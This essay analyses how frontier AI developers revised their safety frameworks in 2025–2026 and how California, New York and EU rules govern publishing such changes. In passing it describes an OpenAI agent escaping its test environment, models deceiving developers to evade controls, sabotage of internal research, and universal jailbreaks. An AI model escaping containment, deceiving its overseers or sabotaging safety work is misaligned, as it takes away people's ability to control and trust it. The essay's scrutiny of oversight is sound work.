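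The largest change to the consequences is in how OpenAI assesses safeguards. Under the Beta, OpenAI would rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model, and the new score would decide whether it could release the model. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score low on a capability test even though a patient attacker could get past the refusals. Version 2 relies instead on the Safeguards Report and the Safety Advisory Group's judgement of it.

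This is a better way to examine safeguards, but it replaced a published release limit with a judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the new structure more sensible and the framework "clearly better" than the old one. Its main complaint is that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance, so the framework is not "much of a commitment". It also credits OpenAI with saying more about the danger of internally using misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. For instance, a model at High for cybersecurity now needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. The post finds the proposed safeguards inadequate, but the Beta barely mentioned the problem.

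OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside access. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers' frameworks change between versions, finds that the Beta promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only a clause under which OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Zhu notes that none of the twelve items reports this change. Outside testing is one of the few ways to learn that a company has misjudged a model's level, and the new clause lets the company decide when to have it done.

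TheZvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the appendix as a change log because it was incomplete. Comparing the old and new versions of the framework confirms this, although OpenAI presented the appendix only as a list of key changes. The appendix describes the new structure well and discloses several large removals, including persuasion. It is least useful for checking whether a particular model would have triggered a duty under the old text but not the new one, which requires comparing the two tables of thresholds.

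### Anthropic narrows its security standard in May

Anthropic's next revision, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. It left both sets of capability thresholds unchanged, so the same models still needed ASL-3 protection. But ASL-3 security no longer had to protect a model against some of the people who might steal it.

The change is in a footnote about insiders. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee directed by a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

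The new definitions distinguish basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. A careless or resentful engineer with ordinary permission to work on those systems therefore counts as sophisticated, and the ASL-3 standard does not require safeguards to stop that person from taking the weights.

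Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. It added that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it argued that the main danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

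The first argument may be right about which route is more likely, but it leaves out how the two are connected. If one thief posts the weights online, everyone can get an unguarded copy, and Anthropic cannot withdraw it. Google DeepMind gives the same warning about its own weapons threshold, saying that a leak "could be highly damaging". It still recommends fairly modest security, because the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning holds for outside attackers but is weaker for insiders, who already have access and might leak a model for reasons unrelated to weapons.

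If the second argument is right that theft hardly matters to the dangers at AI R&D-4, it is unclear why the original rule for that threshold requires a standard designed to prevent theft. Anthropic kept the requirement, and the written case about misaligned models addresses sabotage more directly than that standard does.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards eight days after the revision took effect, so the narrower definition applied from the first time the company used the standard for a released model. The capability thresholds were the same in both versions, so comparing only those would not have revealed the change, though the exclusion is explicit in the change log.

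### xAI and Google revise theirs

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and another version ten days later. Zhu found only one material change between the two, a weakening. Between February and August he counted 34. Of these, 17 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 7 were additions. The counts depend on coding that Zhu did with the help of language models and that no second person checked independently, so the exact split is uncertain. It is clearer that xAI published no account of either revision. Anyone who wanted to know what had changed, or why, had to keep the old file and compare it with the new one.

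Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February and version 3.0 on 22 September. The September revision changed the threshold at which a model's ability to speed up AI research counts as dangerous. In version 2.0, as Zhu quotes it, AI progress had to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment.

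The description is wrong for this level, because Google made the wording vaguer by removing both the multiple and the years it applied to. The years matter because the result depends on the period used for comparison. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025 and reached 2 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the 2020 to 2024 rate, which meets Google's old example, but only a third higher than the 2025 rate. Google could defend either comparison under the new text, since 2025 is also history by then. The "2x" was only an example, so Google was never strictly bound by it, and the rate of AI progress is hard to measure. But it gave outsiders a figure to check the company's judgement against. Google removed its figure five months after OpenAI had added one for a similar danger, while Anthropic kept its own.

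This may have raised or lowered the threshold, depending on how Google reads "substantially". The word could mean 1.5 times, which would lower the threshold, or 3 times, which would raise it.

Other parts of version 3.0 are stricter. Google added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Both Google and OpenAI thought that society could do something about the problem. OpenAI treated this as a reason to handle persuasion elsewhere. Google argued that such harm would develop slowly and that social defences were viable, but it used those points only to justify modest security for the model weights. It kept the threshold, so it still has to test for the ability, though it warns that the definition may change substantially.

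Google also extended its reviews to some unreleased models. If a model has reached one of the levels for AI research, a governance body must now approve a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before Google uses the model internally on a large scale. Flynn and colleagues explained that models at these levels could be dangerous through "undirected action" and because developers were likely to build them into their own work. A rule that applied only before external release would not have covered these risks during internal use.

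By this point, none of the three companies still had a separate threshold for self-replication. Google's list in version 3.0 has no level for it, although it includes an illustrative one for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control. The companies continued to study the danger, but a model's ability to replicate itself would no longer be enough to trigger their strongest duties.

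### The argument over competitor clauses

By September 2025 all three frameworks also allowed a company to consider what its rivals were doing. Anthropic added its clause in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in April 2025. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google considers rivals' actions as part of its ordinary decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 |
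|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Other publicly available models are similarly capable and have weaker protection |
| What the company may do | Lower its required safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that danger | Count its own added risk as low, or accept security that matches other models |
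| Must stay safer than the rival | No | Yes | No |
| Must tell the public | Yes, it must acknowledge the overall risk | Yes | No |

The argument for such clauses is that a strict safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can already get the same help from another company's unprotected model. The safeguard would still block legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which would then have more money and influence. Google makes a related point, that its security recommendations will work only if the whole industry applies them.

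The objection is that every company can reason this way about every other. Once one firm relaxes its safeguards in response to a careless rival, there are two weakly protected models, and a third firm can cite both as reasons to relax its own. Each step may look harmless compared with the situation just before it. A company's promise would then stop binding it under the competitive pressure the promise was meant to resist.

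How much harm the steps do depends on whether one company's model can substitute for another's. In a hypothetical case, four companies have models that could help with the same attack. An attacker has a 10% chance of getting that help from the one careless company's model and a 1% chance from each of the other three. The three careful companies then relax their safeguards, and the chance for each of their models rises to 8%, still below the careless company's 10%.

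If whatever defeats the stronger safeguards also defeats the weaker ones, the attacker's overall chance of success stays at 10%. The competitor clause adds no risk in this case, because the careless company alone determines the total. If the four attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 12.7% (1 − 0.9 × 0.99³) to 29.9% (1 − 0.9 × 0.92³). The true increase probably lies between these cases, since some tricks work on many models and others on only one.

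OpenAI's conditions partly answer the objection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. But in the example, all three companies stay more protective than the careless one throughout, so only the condition on overall risk could restrain them. A company that believes models are close substitutes will find that condition easy to satisfy. None of the three frameworks explicitly requires the company to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

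The argument from substitution is strongest where outsiders misuse a model that they could replace with another, and weak where a company's own model acts against instructions inside the company, because a rival's careless release does not make that model safer. Google partly recognises this. It lists rivals' models among the factors for deciding whether it can release a model that outsiders might misuse, but not among those for models that accelerate AI research. It still considers rivals' models when setting security for both kinds. The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI do not distinguish between the two dangers.

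It is also hard to know what a rival has done. Anthropic can act when another developer is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, which requires forecasting that developer's unreleased work. OpenAI sets a higher standard, requiring rigorous confirmation that the event has already happened. But companies do not publish everything about their safeguards, and a firm under commercial pressure may conclude too readily that its rival's are poor.

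Anthropic and OpenAI would at least have to say publicly that they were relaxing their requirements, which would give other companies and governments a chance to respond. Google sets no such condition, so it could accept a risk partly because of a rival's model without saying so. OpenAI could also take rivals' models into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models above the thresholds. The conditions in the competitor clause, including the public acknowledgement, do not expressly apply to that judgement.

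## 2025 to 2026: laws begin to require that changes be published and explained

xAI rewrote its framework in August 2025 without publishing an account of the changes. A month later, Google made a threshold vaguer but described it as sharper. No American law required either company to publish an accurate explanation of its changes. Between July 2025 and March 2026, California, New York and the European Union adopted rules on what a developer must do when it revises its framework. The rules let developers set their own thresholds, but cover who sees a change, how soon, and with what explanation.

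### California's thirty-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on revision apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must comply with the frameworks they publish and review them at least once a year. They must also publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of making a "material modification".

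A developer can raise a threshold without permission, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. But a company now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material. Google's removal of the "2x" example from its AI research threshold, which came before the law, shows how hard that decision could be. xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 would be easier to judge. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published account of them. His count does not establish a violation, because he counted changes to individual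 commitments and the statute applies to the framework as a whole.

The thirty days start when the change is made, which is looser than Anthropic's 2023 promise to publish every amendment before it took effect. If a hypothetical developer, Acme, raised its cyber threshold on 1 March and released a model on 2 March, its release report could state that the model is below the threshold, but the public might not see the new threshold until 31 March. The statute does not specify which version binds Acme in the meantime.

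The duty also applies only if the developer edits its framework. If Acme raises a threshold just by interpreting the same words differently, it has not changed the document that the statute requires it to publish.

### Europe's changelog goes to the regulator

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps developers can take to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why" it did so, with a version number and a date. This applies to every update, whether or not the signatory considers the change material. The signatory must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days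 of confirming the update.

Under the European code, the regulator gets everything within about a week, but the public may see much less. Signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so outsiders may never get the changelog. California gives the public the framework itself, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but up to thirty days after a change.

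The code is also more specific about the yearly review. A signatory must assess its framework every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident. It must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next year, and record each time it failed to follow the framework and why. California requires only that the company review the framework and update it "as appropriate".

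A legal minimum can also lead a developer to weaken a stricter promise. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its 2026 revision, which Zhu reproduces in part, changed this to at least every twelve months, "to align with regulatory obligations".

One provision of the code could help the AI Office notice when a company changes a threshold it is about to cross. Signatories must describe their risk tiers, the European counterpart of capability thresholds, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a company forecast that it would cross a tier in the autumn and then redefined that tier in the summer, the AI Office would have both the forecast and the new definition, and could ask whether the danger had changed or the company was only trying to avoid crossing the tier.

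### New York follows California

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), finds that the amended act closely tracks California's in many respects. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written while the amendment was pending, describes the same two duties on revision, which are to conduct a review at least once a year and to publish material modifications with a justification within thirty days.

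The amendment weakened the act in other ways. The original law required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing models, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

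A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. If that power extends to the duties on frameworks, the office could define which revisions count as "material", a question California's legislators left open.

### Three duties to report

These laws impose separate duties to report on a model, an incident and a change to the framework, so a company can satisfy one duty while breaching another.

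| What the developer reports | California | EU code | New York, from 2027 | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | At or before release, to the public | Before the model goes on the market, to the AI Office | Transparency report | The release |
| An incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 72 hours | An event that the law describes |
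| A framework change | 30 days, to the public, if material | 5 business days, to the AI Office, for any update | 30 days, to the public, if material | The developer's own edit |

The European deadlines for models and incidents come from BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

California requires a release report whether or not the model has reached one of the developer's thresholds. The law fixes the computing power that makes a model a "frontier model", but the developer's thresholds shape what the report contains, because the report summarises assessments made under the developer's own framework. The developer also has to describe how it decides whether an updated model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. If it counts fewer updates as substantial, it will file fewer reports.

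The law, rather than the developer, defines the events that count as incidents. California lists four:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

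A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event.

A model can therefore show an alarming ability without causing a reportable incident. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment through a software vulnerability and reached the internet, according to a letter to OpenAI from several states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). If such an escape injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, it meets California's definition only if the model used the deception described in the fourth kind of incident. The definition does not depend on whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

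California's law doesn't require a separate report when a model crosses a threshold. If the model is released, the crossing should appear in the release report. If the company only uses the model internally, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law without telling the public that an unreleased model had reached the highest threshold in its framework, unless the framework promised public disclosure.

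### Why two companies wrote second frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when California's law took effect, but both wrote another document to satisfy it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and presented it as a response to the statute's publication requirement. Anthropic lists the framework beside the Responsible Scaling Policy on a page about its *Voluntary Commitments*. OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document on 28 May.

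OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the fuller explanation. OpenAI designates it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of a more detailed framework for the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework continues to define OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law, use different definitions of catastrophic risk and cover models below the legal thresholds for computing power. This division is reasonable, because a company that experiments with its safety policy may not want to fit every change to the terminology of two legal regimes.

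But the laws did not require the companies to separate them. METR (2025) drafted a template for a single framework that marks which clauses come from the EU code, which from California's law and which from neither. A second document also has a legal advantage that OpenAI does not mention in its framework. California penalises a company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework", so a company that names a separate document as that framework can argue that the penalty does not cover promises made only in the other one. It would still be liable for materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it made them.

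OpenAI's compliance document and its Preparedness Framework attach different consequences to similar cyber capabilities. The top two of the compliance document's three cyber tiers closely follow the framework's High and Critical levels, so a model that reaches one of these tiers will usually reach the matching level. In the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance document doesn't include this promise. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it applies the process to models it has released but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

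The compliance document does restore a risk that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework called it persuasion, and the new document includes it as "harmful manipulation", one of four risks. It may have returned because the EU code requires signatories to assess a fixed list of risks. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and still prefers to address it by monitoring models after release.

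OpenAI also made its legal department responsible for deciding which updates to the compliance document are required and for overseeing them. Following California's rule, OpenAI will publish a changelog with justifications for "material" updates within thirty days. Under the European code, every update should have a changelog, though OpenAI could give the AI Office the changelogs for other updates in the unpublished version of the document.

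### Anthropic's threshold in two places

Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times in its first eight months. The table shows the framework's changelog, as Zhu reproduces it, alongside the dates of the voluntary policy.

| Compliance framework | Thresholds changed | Reason in the changelog | Policy versions since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 19 December 2025 | First version | None needed | |
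| 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Tiers in all four risk categories | To fit "evolving threat models and capability assessments" | 3.0 (24 February) |
| 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Automated AI research; novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threats better and clarify how the research threshold works | 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May) |
| 2, 24 July 2026 | Automated AI research | To match version 3.4 of the policy | 3.4 (8 July) |

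Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research twice in under seven weeks. Readers can learn from the changelog that the threshold changed, but not whether a model now has to do more or less to reach it. They could find out by comparing the texts, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the document. California's law requires a developer to publish the modified framework but does not expressly require it to keep the old one available. The AI Office should hold the versions of any company that has signed the code, but outsiders cannot consult its files.

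The history of Anthropic's voluntary policy is easier to check than that of the document it wrote to comply with a transparency law. Anthropic keeps a public log of the policy's versions, and since May 2025 it has published a redline, a copy marked with every change to the text, for each revision except version 3.0.

Keeping a threshold in two documents also means that they can disagree. Anthropic changed the policy on 8 July and updated the compliance framework to match on 24 July. For sixteen days, a model could in principle have reached the threshold in one document and not in the other. The policy set out what Anthropic had promised the public, but California could presumably have penalised only violations of the compliance framework. This gap was short, but the law does not limit how long one can last. If only the compliance framework counts as the framework the law requires, a change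 to the policy alone does not trigger the thirty-day deadline.

The July entry shows how little a justification may contain. Anthropic's stated reason for changing the threshold is that it had changed the threshold elsewhere. That is true, and readers can use it to find the other change, but they have to look in the policy or its announcements for the actual reason.

Companies can also move commitments between the documents. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework, and Zhu found that the company's explanation of the revision never connected the two documents. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the audits. The move may have strengthened the commitments, since California can penalise a company for breaking those in its compliance framework.

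Zhu proposes that the laws require a list of every material change and its direction. This list would provide information missing from Anthropic's changelog, but readers would still need the old text to verify it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

An early public dispute under California's law concerned the meaning of a threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required High cyber models to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s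 new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report on the model, where it had clarified that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not demonstrated that autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

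The reply depends on whether OpenAI interpreted a trigger or changed one. Requiring two conditions instead of one makes the trigger harder to meet. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI chose between two readings. If it was clear, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode maintained, OpenAI raised the threshold in a report on a single model without changing the framework.

OpenAI's position is also weaker on autonomy than on cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but as below the threshold for autonomy because its tests had not shown the ability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.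 If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, the safeguards would have been much harder to avoid.

Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its framework nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company adopt a framework of its choice and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework and briefly justifying the change. It can fairly answer that it stated its reading openly when it released the model. That would help against a charge of misleading the public, because the statute exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

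The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since February, OpenAI has named its compliance document as its framework under the law, and that document has no rule requiring misalignment safeguards for a model at the second cyber tier. A similar complaint today would therefore also raise the question of whether the law covers OpenAI's other framework. A complainant could point out that OpenAI says the two frameworks "together" set out its practices, and OpenAI could answer that the law applies only to the one it named.

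The same uncertainty affects a more serious allegation. After the July 2026 escape, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before continuing development. The safeguard requirement comes from the Preparedness Framework, so if California can enforce only the compliance document, OpenAI's promise to halt development is still voluntary.

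## February to August 2026: Anthropic moves from threshold triggers to regular reports

OpenAI still promises to halt work on a Critical model, though the promise may be only voluntary. Anthropic gave up its closest equivalent in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, commits the company to hold back a dangerous model only in a few situations that depend on its rivals. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has reached a threshold. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

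### From a testing schedule to a calendar

Anthropic's previous policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Anthropic kept the results internal until it deployed the model, when it had to publish a summary. A model used only internally could therefore be assessed without the public hearing of it. Under version 3.0, a report can come due simply because time has passed.

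Reports on a fixed schedule don't become more frequent when AI progress speeds up, although a sudden acceleration is one of the dangers the policy is meant to catch. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute was growing about 35-fold per year. At that pace, the fourfold rise that triggered tests under the old rule takes 4.7 months (12 × ln 4 / ln 35), so the old and new rules require new assessments about equally often. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold rise would take 2.3 months and the old rule would require tests twice as often, while the Risk Reports would still come every three to six months.

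Extra disclosures between reports partly make up for this. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It must do the same within thirty days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. But the thirty days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when the model is first used, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

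Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, changing the reporting rules each time. The table compares version 3.0 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Rule | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Public models covered | All those deployed at publication | All those deployed on a coverage date up to 30 days earlier |
| Internal models covered | Those with significant risks beyond the public models', for any threshold | Those whose misalignment or automated research risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report |
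| Unredacted copies for staff | All with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Redactions in the public copy | As few as possible | Also disclosed one by one, with brief reasons where possible |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic consults its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust must approve |
| Power to demand a review | None for the Trust | The Trust may request one |

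Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to rush very recent events into a report. This is sensible, but it can delay disclosure. If Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after the coverage date, the first regular report to cover it may come seven months later, and only the thirty-day rule could bring disclosure forward.

The rule on internal models covered risks from chemical and biological weapons in version 3.0, but does not in version 3.4. These risks are probably smaller when only employees can use a model, though someone could still steal it. The changelog mentions changes to the reports' scope and to the updates between them, but not the removal of these weapons.

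The limit on unredacted copies also weakens a check on excessive redaction. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that many employees would see the full report and could object if the public copy hid too much. It now wants to limit some highly sensitive information to a smaller group as the company grows. Anthropic can choose who is in that group, though 200 readers is still a lot.

### Who checks the reports

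Since April, the Trust has been able to require Anthropic to get an outside review, which may stay private. Anthropic must also get an outside review, with public comments, if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has reached the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher could not tell from the public version whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make that finding. Reviewers then see everything Anthropic can legally share and may publish their disagreements.

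Anthropic judged that no model needed such a review in February, but it ran a trial anyway. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had also seen unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later issued an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. People who read only Anthropic's report would have seen the risk described as "very low" without learning that METR found the argument inadequate.

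Redaction remains a problem even with outside review. In November METR published a study of the pace of Anthropic's development, based on internal data and interviews with staff. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

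### What Anthropic still has to do at a threshold

Version 3.0 lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require security at about SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its recommendations for the industry.

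Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had kept the opening commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since removed that commitment and the list of capabilities that needed investigation, to which it had added cyberattacks in 2024. None of the policy's four current thresholds covers hacking, so none required Anthropic to hold back a model on those grounds. According to the website ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic nevertheless kept its model Mythos 5 from general release because of its offensive cyber ability, and released the same weights under the name Fable 5 once it had broader filters.

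The thresholds also no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and version 3.0 does not repeat the 2024 promise to notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the level at which a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The removal had little effect on disclosure, because Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the new sabotage threshold applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible. But Anthropic no longer had to say whether a model was below AI R&D-4 at a time when it was finding this hard to determine.

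Anthropic retained a commitment to delay when it is ahead of competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a second commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.

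These rules reverse the burden of proof in the old competitor clause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to have its safeguards in place unless it could point to a careless rival. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it can show that no rival is close, or that all of them are careful. So if Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it can now go ahead, whereas the old rule required the safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

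Some press accounts made the change sound narrower than it is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy, as worded, does not require a competitor to have released anything for Anthropic to continue development.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, its report must now compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The old clause required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but not to make this comparison.

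Anthropic also remains free to stop, which it made explicit in April. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic had added safeguards in these cases, but found that its own uncertainty left it with little to persuade other companies or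 governments. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

To support its third reason, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, a standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for novel weapons and automated research call for roughly SL4. SL4 may also be beyond one company, or too expensive for a company whose rivals don't pay for it, but RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show either.

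Uncertain measurements could also have justified a stricter rule. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if the company could not make the case that it was safe. Anthropic found that rule workable for ASL-3, whose safeguards it says came at a reasonable cost. The next set of safeguards differed in cost and in who else would have to adopt them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He writes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

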